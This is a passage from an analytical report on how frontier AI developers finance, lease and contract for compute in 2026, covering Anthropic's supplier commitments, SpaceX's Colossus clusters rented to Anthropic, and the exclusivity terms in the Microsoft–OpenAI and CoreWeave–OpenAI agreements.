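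Leased chips are close enough to owned ones that adding the rent for the days of a training run to building and energy costs gives a sensible estimate of the run's cost. But the legal owner matters when tracing capital spending, because the vehicle that owns the chips spent the money rather than Anthropic.

Anthropic has also made long commitments for power, as it would have to if it owned the clusters. Some of its dedicated power and data center agreements last twenty years, rise in price every year, and require it to pay for computing whether or not it uses it. If the annual increase were 3%, a payment of $100 million in the first year would reach about $175 million in the twentieth.

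Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired power plants, and Anthropic must pay for the fuel whatever the price. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units (MMBtu) for each MWh. If gas rose from $4 to $8 per MMBtu, a plant supplying 1 GW all year would cost an extra $245 million a year to run. That is much less than the roughly $8 billion a year that the chips cost in the example, so the length of the agreements is a bigger risk than the fuel price.

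### Money from the suppliers

Three suppliers have offered Anthropic up to $77 billion of further financing: $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

Broadcom's money can pay only for chips. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees under an equipment lease, and Anthropic can cover them by issuing notes to Broadcom instead of paying cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during the agreement's "Breach Period." Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid fees would grow to $1.56 billion after five years at the lower rate. Fees covered by notes still belong in the training budget, even though Anthropic has paid no cash for them.

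Broadcom could lose up to $71 billion, plus interest, on the notes and the guarantee if they cover different chips. If they cover the same chips, the exposures partly overlap, because any rent Broadcom finances would help repay the debt it has guaranteed.

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. Anthropic can request a further $20 billion until December 2030 if it meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its computing agreements with other companies. It had drawn none of this by June 30. The $20 billion falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public offering, and Google can defer the funding that depends on revenue.

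Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in April. Another $15 billion from Amazon becomes available in $5 billion steps as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free notes that haven't converted into shares because converting them would take its stake above a 12% cap. When the notes fall due, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under some of their commercial contracts.

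Microsoft owns shares as well, but the prospectus exhibits that Rijo lists include no financing agreement with it.

Google may also have helped Anthropic rent data centers. The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026) reports that by June Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease US data centers with over 1 GW of capacity, and that its executives had discussed having Google guarantee the rent. The prospectus confirms that some cloud and chip partners have provided capital or credit support for the build-out, but that doesn't prove Google agreed to guarantee the rent.

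### Who would absorb a fall in demand

If Anthropic needed less computing than it has contracted for, it would bear the first losses. It can leave the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027, but it would still owe its cloud minimums and chip rent. The three cloud minimums alone average about $34 billion a year. If Anthropic needed only 70% of the capacity they cover, it would pay about $10 billion a year for computing it didn't use.

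At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year and its costs other than computing stayed at about $31 billion, computing commitments of about $70 billion in the first year and about $117 billion a year after that would use up the cash and investments around the end of 2028. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The $56 billion to $63 billion from that sale would last another eight or nine months. Canceling contracts would make the money last longer.

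If Anthropic then stopped paying, the losses would spread to its suppliers and their investors.

| What Anthropic pays for | Who loses if it stops paying | What they could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Google's and Amazon's cloud services | Google and Amazon | Chips they can use themselves or rent to others |
| Microsoft's cloud services | Microsoft, which may still owe rent to its own suppliers | Capacity for other customers |
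| TPUs from the Apollo vehicle | Its shareholders, the B noteholders and Broadcom | Proceeds from selling or leasing the chips |
| Data center space | Building owners and their lenders, unless somebody has guaranteed the rent | Rent from another tenant |
| Dedicated power | Plant owners and their lenders | Sales to another customer |

Google is in the best position to reuse returned machines, because it already runs search, advertising and its own AI models on TPUs. Amazon has other cloud customers, but Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of the $578 billion of contracted cloud work that Amazon reported at the end of September. Both companies would also lose money on their Anthropic shares. Anthropic could not rely on Google's financing to rescue it, because Google can defer the money tied to revenue targets when Anthropic's revenue is falling.

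A lender can move a rack of TPUs to another site, but the owners of buildings and power plants have fewer options. Global Data Center Hub points out that a gas plant built for Anthropic's computers can't be moved in the same way. Its owner could sell the electricity elsewhere only if the plant had a large enough connection to the grid.

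## What xAI owns, leases and rents out

xAI built its own data centers, so its capex should be a better guide to its computing capacity than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But an investment firm financed some of the chips, SpaceX has merged xAI's accounts into its own, and Anthropic now rents the whole of xAI's first large cluster.

### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

xAI's two main sites are in Memphis, Tennessee. It built Colossus 1 in 2024 inside the shell of an existing factory and had the first cluster running in 122 days, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its stock-market prospectus. The first cluster at Colossus 2 took 91 days. SpaceX compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center, though reusing a factory shell saves much of the construction.

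| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power in mid-2026 | About 0.3 GW | About 0.7 GW |
| Capacity at the end of 2025 | About 300,000 H100-equivalents | About 250,000 H100-equivalents |
| Planned capacity | No expansion announced | About 1.4 million H100-equivalents |
| Chips | More than 220,000 Nvidia H100s, H200s and GB200s | Nvidia chips, including GB200s |
| Users | Anthropic | SpaceX and Anthropic |

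The capacity figures are estimates by Epoch AI. Including smaller sites in Portland and Georgia, it estimates that xAI had a total of 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 0.7 GW for Colossus 2 is the 1.0 GW that SpaceX reported for both sites in June, minus the other site's share. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SpaceX's computing capacity rose from 0.4 GW in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.4 GW a year later.

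SpaceX reports capex for its whole AI business, which includes the social network X, rather than for each site. That capex was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At $40,000 to $50,000 per installed accelerator, the accelerators in Colossus 1 would have cost $9 billion to $11 billion.

The buildings cost less than the chips they house. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the prospectus gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, a figure SpaceX later deleted. That figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, since the buildings at Abilene cost about $12.5 million per megawatt and the Nvidia hardware there about $33 million.

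### The Valor leases

Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm, finances some of the chips for xAI's data centers. An xAI subsidiary called CTC sold GPUs to Valor and leased them back, according to Fortune (2026). Companies use this arrangement, called a sale and leaseback, to raise cash from equipment they want to keep using.

Under the accounting rules, the deal is a sale only if the buyer gets control of the equipment. SpaceX's auditor, PwC, concluded that CTC had kept control of the GPUs, which made Valor a lender with the chips as collateral. SpaceX therefore reports about $9 billion of debt to Valor. Fortune infers that the companies wanted to keep this financing off the balance sheet and that PwC refused. Neither company responded to its questions. If the deal had counted as a sale, the balance sheet would still have shown a lease liability, but not a loan.

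When a sale and leaseback fails this test, the seller keeps the chips on its balance sheet and depreciates them. If CTC bought the chips before selling them to Valor, their price also counts as capex, even though Valor supplied the money. xAI and Anthropic both pay investors for the use of chips, but Anthropic's leased TPUs add nothing to its capex.

The $9 billion is only part of what SpaceX owes. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* puts the lease obligations to Valor at more than $20 billion, only some of which come from failed sales. Batycka, in *SpaceX related party maze puts Valor and Musk in creditors' spotlight*, describes three lease agreements, together worth close to $20 billion, which SpaceX guarantees. The amount above $9 billion could be future interest, chips that Valor had yet to deliver, or leases that passed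 the test.

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX restated its earlier accounts to include xAI. The $12.7 billion of AI capex in 2025 is therefore money that xAI spent before the acquisition, and adding it to xAI's own figures for that year would count it twice.

The acquisition also gave the Memphis sites a financially stronger backer. In 2025 the AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion, while SpaceX's satellite internet business had an operating profit of $4.4 billion. SpaceX planned to raise about $75 billion from its stock-market listing in June. SpaceX took on the debt to Valor, which created a conflict of interest because Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

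SpaceX's statement that it "owns and operates" the two sites fairly describes who controls them and who loses money if the chips fall in value. But Valor has a claim on some of the chips, and if Anthropic rents any of those, three companies have a stake in the same machines.

### Anthropic's contracts

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs. SpaceX's prospectus later gave the price and included part of Colossus 2 in the deal. The companies then enlarged the deal several times. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12 with those in Anthropic's prospectus of October 26.

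| | June terms | October terms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Capacity | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at both sites | Nvidia GPUs, number not given |
| End of term | May 2029 | 2029, month not given |
| Either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
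| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

The notice period is still 90 days, but both companies must now wait longer before they can give notice. Anthropic's filing of November 10 had the same terms, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December.

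The contracts may also end later than before. Even if Anthropic had paid the full $3.1 billion every month since May 2026, it would have spent only about $115 billion by the end of May 2029, less than the stated maximum of $120.5 billion. Either the new agreements run past that month or the maximum is more than Anthropic is expected to pay.

Much less than $120.5 billion is certain. If Anthropic gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could, it would pay between $12 billion and $19 billion from the start of December until it left, or 10% to 15% of that total. SpaceX's accounts show a similar gap. The cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion of contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE, although the June terms with Anthropic alone were worth at least $43.75 billion. The smaller figure probably excludes the months that either side could cancel.

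Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short commitment. When the Securities and Exchange Commission asked why SpaceX had not filed the agreements, SpaceX replied that it did not substantially depend on them, partly because either side could end them on 90 days' notice. It added that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models.

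The June price works out to $5.27 per GPU-hour, more than twice the $2.35 that a one-year H100 contract cost in March. Much of the difference comes from the newer chips, although Epoch AI suggested in May that Anthropic might be paying a large premium. If the 105,000 GPUs beyond Colossus 1 are GB200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, Anthropic was paying about $3.04 an hour per H100-equivalent. That is 30% more than the March price, and rents were still rising.

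SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. If so, SpaceX received about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure that quarter. The sum roughly matches Anthropic's spending on short-term commitments, so most of Anthropic's short-term capacity was probably in Memphis. At $3.1 billion a month, a quarter would cost $9.3 billion.

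SpaceX also rents compute to Google and Reflection AI, a smaller developer. Google pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Reflection AI pays $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). With Anthropic at its full rate, the three would together pay about $50 billion a year.

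### Where Grok and Claude run

SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in May 2026, according to a passage from its prospectus that Willison (2026) reproduced. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the company had moved its training there from Colossus 1. The prospectus passage does not give the number of accelerators, so readers cannot tell how much of the site the run used. It also describes a single moment, and a developer can move later stages of training elsewhere.

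Anthropic first used the capacity for inference. Techopedia's *Anthropic AI's Thirst for Processing is Consuming Nearly All SpaceX's GPU Capacity* reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, wrote in May that the company was "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus," and later that it would add GB200 capacity at Colossus 2 throughout June. The Deep Dive reported that the computers would mainly serve Claude subscribers.

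Counting the first $1.25 billion a month as training spending would therefore be a mistake. The evidence is weaker for the capacity Anthropic added after June, since Brown's statements came before most of it. Renting computers in Memphis for inference could also free machines elsewhere for training, so the contract could increase Anthropic's training capacity even if no training took place in Memphis.

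### How to count a cluster rented to a rival

Colossus 1 made up about 55% of the Memphis capacity at the end of 2025. An estimate of xAI's largest possible training run based on its capex up to then would have been roughly right in January 2026. By the summer, the same method would have included 300,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic, a competitor, was using. The capex and depreciation still appear in SpaceX's accounts, but the machines should now be counted in Anthropic's computing capacity. Counting them for both developers would be double counting, like adding Oracle's capex to OpenAI's rent.

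The rented share of Colossus 2 is harder to subtract. Under the June terms, Anthropic had about 560,000 H100-equivalents at the two sites, again assuming that the additional chips were GB200s. If all three tenants pay the same price per H100-equivalent, their payments of $4.17 billion a month would cover almost 1.9 million. But Colossus 1 and the planned Colossus 2 add up to only 1.7 million, and SpaceX needs some of that for Grok. Either SpaceX has built more than Epoch AI expected in May, or it charges more for the newer capacity. The payments alone don't show which, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much computing power SpaceX has left for itself.

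At $50,000 each, the 325,000 GPUs in the June terms would cost about $16 billion. Anthropic's rent would repay SpaceX that amount in 13 months, before electricity and other running costs. Morningstar calculated that the rent would repay even double the disclosed cost in 2.2 months, but it seems to have used the construction cost without the chips. SpaceX also wasn't sure to receive 13 months of rent, since the June terms allowed Anthropic to leave after about six.

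SpaceX can spend the rent on new chips, which will count toward its own capacity once they are running. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that SpaceX's capex, including rockets and satellites, was $19.6 billion in the third quarter. The AI business, which SpaceX now calls "Super Intelligence," had revenue of $7.56 billion that quarter, and Anthropic probably provided two-thirds of it.

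Having tenants also changes what SpaceX's own training runs cost. The illustrative run of 216 million chip-hours uses up $269 million of hardware value and electricity. If a tenant would pay $5.27 for each of those hours, SpaceX gives up $1.14 billion of rent by training its own model. The $269 million figure is the right one when the machines would otherwise sit idle. During a shortage, the forgone rent better measures the run's cost to the company, although it never appears in the accounts as an expense.

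### Owning or renting

SpaceX argues that owning its computers lets it train models faster and at lower cost, without depending on suppliers. It did build quickly, but Anthropic started using Colossus 1 within days of announcing the contract, which is faster than anyone can build a data center. Renting is quicker when another company has finished machines to rent out, and in 2026 few companies did. Anthropic had asked its main cloud suppliers for more capacity than they would provide, according to Parekh's summary of its draft prospectus.

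The cost depends on how long the developer can keep using the machines. Suppose it buys the illustrative cluster of 100,000 accelerators for $5 billion and pays 10% interest. It also pays for electricity and a powered shell, which 22V Research estimates costs $2 million per megawatt a year. The table shows how long the developer must use the cluster before buying becomes cheaper than renting, even if the chips are worth nothing afterward.

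| Rent per accelerator-hour | Time until buying is cheaper |
|---|---|
| $3.00 | About 35 months |
| $5.27 | About 16 months |

Repairs and staff would lengthen both periods, and any resale value would shorten them. SpaceX's contracts suggest that used chips had a high value in 2026. SpaceX found a tenant for all of Colossus 1, including its H100s, which Nvidia launched in 2022, and Musk said in November that Google wanted more capacity. That value could fall quickly, because Anthropic and Google can both leave in 2027. If they left because demand had fallen, SpaceX would still owe Valor for the chips and would have trouble finding new tenants.

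Ownership also requires far more money upfront. From January 2025 to March 2026, SpaceX's AI business spent $20.4 billion on capex and had revenue of $4.0 billion. xAI could build on that scale only because it had investors and lenders willing to wait, and later a parent company with profits from satellites. OpenAI looked for similar financing in 2025 and found it too expensive.

A renter can choose among chips more easily than an owner can. Anthropic uses chips from several designers, while the Memphis sites run on Nvidia's. SpaceX plans to make its own chips with Tesla and Intel, but as of June the companies had not agreed on any specific project.

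An owner also bears the risk of problems with the site. In July 2026, a lawsuit asked a court to shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus 2 because SpaceX was running them without the required permits, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*. A shutdown would interrupt SpaceX's own training and could cost it part of the rent from Anthropic. Anthropic would lose computers, but it has other suppliers.

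The freedom to leave, often cited as an advantage of renting, depends on the contract. Anthropic has that freedom in Memphis but not with Google or Amazon, and SpaceX can end the Memphis agreements on the same 90 days' notice. A developer that trains its models on a rival's machines could therefore have 90 days to find another cluster. However, SpaceX can't take back the machines for Grok before April 2027 without Anthropic's consent.

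## What exclusivity terms give the developer and the supplier

Anthropic has sole use of Colossus 1 but could lose the whole site on 90 days' notice, so sole use of a cluster doesn't guarantee continued access. Companies and reporters call this kind of arrangement "exclusive", but they also use the word for several largely unrelated ones. Some limit the size of the developer's training runs, while others only affect where it sells its models.

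### Five terms

| Term | What it requires | Effect on the developer's largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to buy from one supplier | The developer gets all its computing from that supplier | The run can't exceed the largest cluster the supplier will provide |
| Right of first refusal | The developer lets the supplier match any outside offer before accepting it | Delay, and possibly a different cluster from the one the developer wanted |
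| Exclusive use | The supplier keeps particular capacity for one customer | The developer can count on that capacity for the length of the contract |
| Exclusive right to sell | The developer sells its models only through that supplier's cloud | No direct effect |
| "Primary partner" | Nothing, unless the contract gives the phrase a meaning | None from the label itself |

Suppose a developer's main supplier can offer a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, and another cloud company has a cluster of 200,000 available. If the developer must buy all its computing from the main supplier, its largest training run is limited to 100,000 accelerators, however much money it has, unless the main supplier rents the larger cluster and subleases it to the developer.

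Under a right of first refusal, the developer can negotiate for the larger cluster but must then offer the same deal to its main supplier. If the main supplier declines, the developer gets all 200,000 accelerators. If it accepts, the developer may get them later or at several sites, unless the contract requires the supplier to match the delivery date and location as well as the price. The right can also discourage other suppliers from bidding, since they could spend months negotiating a contract that a competitor then takes.

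Exclusive use prevents the supplier from giving 30,000 of the accelerators to someone else halfway through a run, but it doesn't make the cluster any larger.

An exclusive right to sell applies to finished models and usually covers the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model. It can still affect training indirectly: if API requests must run in one supplier's cloud, the developer can't move them elsewhere to free that supplier's best cluster for a training run.

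### Microsoft and OpenAI since 2019

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, so the size of OpenAI's training runs depended on how much Microsoft was willing to build. According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft leased far more new data center space from early 2023 to mid-2024 than the other hyperscalers combined, mainly because of OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that the company had increased training capacity for OpenAI's models tenfold every 18 months.

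Exclusivity probably did little to limit OpenAI's training runs while Microsoft was expanding at that rate. But in the second half of 2024, Microsoft gave up many sites it had planned to lease, and Oracle and other competitors took some of them.

Microsoft (2025) announced in January that year that it would replace its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI rent from another company if Microsoft chose not to supply the capacity. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models." The API stayed exclusive to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so OpenAI gained more freedom in training its models than in selling them.

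The change allowed OpenAI to work with Oracle on Stargate, GeekWire reported at the time. In March, CoreWeave (2025) announced a contract to supply OpenAI with "dedicated compute capacity" for training and services. OpenAI later trained Astra-6 on Oracle's machines in Abilene. Under the original terms, it could have done so only if Microsoft had rented the machines itself or agreed to an exception.

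OpenAI (2025) announced in October that Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could sign with any supplier without first offering Microsoft the deal. It signed a contract with Amazon in early November. OpenAI could also run products other than the API, such as ChatGPT, on any cloud, and sell API access to US national security customers whichever cloud they used. Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host the API until an independent panel verified that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been achieved.

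At the same time, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, five times what it planned to spend on all computing in 2026. The commitment doesn't stop OpenAI from using other suppliers, but it can't spend the money it owes Microsoft on a larger cluster somewhere else.

The October agreement also limited the size of some training runs by Microsoft, the supplier. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models had to stay below certain computing thresholds. The companies did not publish the thresholds, though OpenAI described them as much larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

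When OpenAI later announced new funding and partners, the two companies said in a Microsoft blog post that the October terms had not changed. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment that lets OpenAI serve all its products, including the API, through any cloud provider. OpenAI must still release its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Index.vn connected the amendment to a legal risk over OpenAI's deal with Amazon.

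OpenAI was already free to rent training clusters before the April amendment. The amendment let it move API traffic away from Azure, which might leave more of its Azure capacity for training. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported a revision with much the same terms in July. That report may have been a late account of the April agreement.

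Microsoft remained a very large supplier to OpenAI, and probably its largest, twenty months after losing its exclusivity. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI provided $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of the total. OpenAI's planned computing budget for the year averages $12.5 billion a quarter. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $10 billion probably includes the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft.

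### What "primary" means in practice

The April announcement calls Microsoft OpenAI's "primary cloud partner," but that label doesn't establish whether Microsoft or Oracle has the larger total commitment from OpenAI. The $300 billion Oracle contract is larger than the $250 billion Azure commitment. However, the Azure commitment came on top of earlier ones of unknown size, so Microsoft's total could be larger than Oracle's.

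Anthropic has a similar relationship with Amazon. Anthropic named Amazon Web Services (AWS) its primary cloud provider in 2023, when Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion. In 2024, Anthropic made AWS its "primary cloud and training partner," and Amazon invested another $4 billion. Amazon said Anthropic would train and deploy future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. In 2026, Anthropic still called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads."

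By then, Anthropic had committed to pay more to Google, which has no comparable title, than to Amazon. Its minimum payments average about $17 billion a year under the Google contract and $11 billion under the Amazon contract. Anthropic also owes more than $125 billion in rent on leased TPUs. These sums cover inference as well as training, so Amazon could still provide most of the training capacity. But an outsider who assumed from Amazon's title that it supplies Anthropic's largest cluster could easily be wrong.

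Despite the label, Anthropic also trains on other companies' chips and sells through other clouds. Customers can use Claude through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to Converge Digest.

In its partnership with Amazon, Anthropic has helped the company's chip designers develop new generations of Trainium and has written kernels, small programs that control the chip's calculations directly. Kernels written for Trainium don't run on a TPU, so this work makes it cheaper for Anthropic to start its next run on Trainium than to switch. Some of Amazon's financing depends on capacity milestones, which could matter too. The technical work and the financing probably influence where Anthropic trains more than the word "primary" does.

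### CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI

Cloud companies rarely publish their contracts with AI developers, but CoreWeave disclosed its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, with some passages removed, in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and CoreWeave's, Michael Intrator, signed it in May 2025. It covers "bare metal" computing, in which the customer gets whole servers and installs its own software.

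The agreement sets general rules, and separate order forms specify the machines and the fees. An order form prevails if the two conflict, so OpenAI may have better or worse terms for a particular cluster than those in the main agreement.

| Subject | What the main agreement provides | What CoreWeave redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machines | Exclusive use of a specified amount and type of computing | Nothing in the definition |
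| Substitution | CoreWeave may make like-for-like changes that cause no delay or loss of performance | A passage at the end of the clause |
| Late delivery | OpenAI may cancel an order if an event outside CoreWeave's control stops or delays the service for 30 days | The cap on damages |
| Priority | No visible clause ranks OpenAI against other customers | Unknown |
| Termination | Either company may leave if the other commits a material breach and doesn't fix it, or becomes insolvent | The time allowed to fix a breach, the length of the transition period, and what OpenAI owes if it fails to pay |

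Exclusive use is defined by an amount and type of computing rather than specific servers, so CoreWeave can replace a server with an identical one. It can't install a slower chip to save money, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to change any technical specification in the order form. Moving half of a training cluster to another state would probably violate these rules, because it would make the machines less suitable for training. For accounting purposes, such a narrow right to swap machines makes the contract more likely to contain a lease.

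CoreWeave also can't suspend the service to help another customer. It may suspend it to obey a legal order or a regulator, for maintenance, because of events such as natural disasters, or if OpenAI doesn't pay. OpenAI owes nothing for service it doesn't receive, unless its own breach of the agreement caused the legal order. CoreWeave must give at least five business days' notice of planned maintenance, or 24 hours for critical work, which is enough time to save a copy of the model and pause the training run.

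CoreWeave can't end the contract even if OpenAI or its users break the law or CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy. CoreWeave's only remedy is compensation for claims that other people bring against it. This protects a training run unusually well, because OpenAI can't lose the cluster in a dispute over how it uses the computers.

The lack of a visible priority clause matters mainly for new capacity, because OpenAI doesn't have to compete for machines that CoreWeave has already dedicated to it. But if CoreWeave receives 50,000 new accelerators and has promised 100,000 to its customers, nothing in the visible text puts OpenAI first. An order form with a firm delivery date would help OpenAI, though other customers may have firm dates too.

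OpenAI has limited protection against delay. Neither company can claim lost revenue from the other, apart from exceptions such as gross negligence, so if a late cluster delayed a new model by three months, OpenAI generally couldn't recover the sales it missed. It could try to end the contract for breach, but it would then need another cluster.

The agreement has no visible clause that lets either company leave simply because it wants to. If the agreement ends early, CoreWeave must keep providing the service at OpenAI's expense for a transition period, which might be long enough for OpenAI to finish a training run. If CoreWeave ended the contract because of OpenAI's breach, it could sell the servers or reassign them to another customer. It would have to deduct any sale proceeds from what OpenAI owes, and OpenAI would have to pay the rest.

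### The case for interchangeable machines

In the same podcast interview, Nadella explained why Microsoft didn't want to build even more dedicated capacity for OpenAI. Microsoft wants a "fungible" fleet, meaning one that can switch among customers, models and kinds of work. Nadella gave several reasons:

- A supplier with one huge customer depends on that customer, which may eventually build its own data centers.
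- New chips need different power and cooling, so a company that builds everything at once has to live with one generation for four or five years.
- A new model design could make a network built for the old one obsolete.
- Some customers need computers in particular countries because of data laws, and a giant training site in Texas can't serve them.
- Much of Microsoft's profit comes from the storage, databases and other services that ordinary cloud customers buy along with accelerators.

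Sharing a cluster also saves the supplier money. Suppose two developers each need 100,000 accelerators for a 90-day run. A supplier that dedicates a cluster to each must buy 200,000. If the developers can share one cluster by training at different times, the supplier needs only 100,000 and saves $5 billion, assuming a price of $50,000 per accelerator. But one developer has to wait if both want to train at the same time.

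Sharing therefore conflicts with exclusive use. Nadella described "the ability to evict a workload and then schedule another workload" as a key part of running a fungible fleet. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI is designed to prevent that. A supplier can offer both kinds of service, as Microsoft does, but it can't share machines it has reserved for one customer. Nadella said that Microsoft limits how much of its business comes from supplying bare metal to AI developers.

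A fungible fleet can still include very large clusters. On an earnings call in October 2025, Microsoft said its fleet would handle every stage of AI work, from the first phase of training onward. It also said its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin would grow to 2 GW. A developer could train a frontier model at a site like that if Microsoft agreed to reserve enough of it for long enough.

In the interview, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Nadella that Microsoft had helped create a competitor by letting OpenAI's business go to Oracle, which was on course to overtake Microsoft in data center capacity by the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 GW in 2028, but lowered its forecast to about 9.5 GW after Microsoft slowed down. At the average price in OpenAI's Oracle contract, the missing 3.5 GW or so would bring in about $47 billion a year in revenue.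 Gross profit would be about $16 billion a year at the 35% gross margin Patel attributed to Oracle.

The shortage of 2026 strengthened Patel's argument, since owners could lease out almost any working cluster. Nadella worried about what would happen if demand fell or one customer failed, and that hasn't been tested. Microsoft is better prepared for either than Oracle is. OpenAI provides about 11% of Microsoft's revenue but could account for up to 45% of Oracle's undelivered work.

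CoreWeave, which specializes in dedicated capacity, has also tried to depend less on any one customer. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, the largest customer's share of its contracted future revenue fell from 85% to no more than 35% during the year. CoreWeave did this by signing more customers, which doesn't require interchangeable machines.

Renting also gives Microsoft flexibility. Nadella said the company would lease buildings or rent GPUs from others when it was short of capacity. Microsoft can let those contracts expire. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reported in November that Microsoft had declined to renew a contract with Oracle and was turning off the machines.

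### Exclusive use compared with ownership

Some people in the industry treat exclusive use as equivalent to ownership. The CoreWeave agreement comes close to ownership for a training run on machines that already work. The supplier can't take the machines back for a better-paying customer, and most of the interruptions the agreement allows would affect an owner too. Courts, regulators and storms can shut down a company's own data center, and all servers need maintenance.

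However, this depends on the contract's termination terms. In Memphis, once SpaceX is free to give notice, Anthropic couldn't be sure of completing a run longer than 90 days. A visitor to either site would see a building full of GPUs working for one developer.

A developer that leases its cluster also depends on the supplier staying solvent. If CoreWeave became insolvent, OpenAI could leave the contract, but it would want to keep using the machines. Bankruptcy law often lets a bankrupt company abandon contracts, and lenders may have claims on the servers. An owner that borrowed to buy its chips can also lose them, but only if it fails to pay its own debts.

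An owner has more options than a lessee when it doesn't need its machines. SpaceX could rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic because it controlled the site. OpenAI can use CoreWeave's servers to serve its own customers, but it can't rent them out without CoreWeave's agreement.

Exclusive use gives the least protection before the machines exist. CoreWeave planned to supply OpenAI from a 260 MW campus that Core Scientific was building in Denton, Texas. According to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025), rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete, which delayed construction by about 60 days. The completion date slipped by several months.

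In January 2026, CoreWeave had more than 16,000 GPUs running at the Texas data center, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). If those were GB200s, they provided about 40,000 H100-equivalents. By July the site had about 253,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, which lists OpenAI as the likely user. Counting the whole campus in January would have overestimated OpenAI's capacity there roughly sixfold.

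Bad weather might have allowed OpenAI to cancel after 30 days, if the delay counted as unforeseeable and unavoidable under the contract. But OpenAI would only have gotten its money back, at a time when computers were scarce. Intrator told investors in November 2025 that a customer affected by a data center delay would keep the contract at its original value, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Microsoft, by contrast, had reduced its contracts with CoreWeave after earlier delays at Denton, and OpenAI later agreed to rent servers there, according to iTiger's unsigned article *US AI Data Center Narrative Shifts*.

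If the illustrative cluster of 100,000 accelerators is delayed by 60 days, the developer loses 144 million chip-hours, two-thirds of its 90-day run, and saves $432 million in rent at $3 per chip-hour. Replacing those hours at November's on-demand price of $5.45 would cost $785 million, $353 million more than the developer saved. The developer also might not find that many accelerators in one place.

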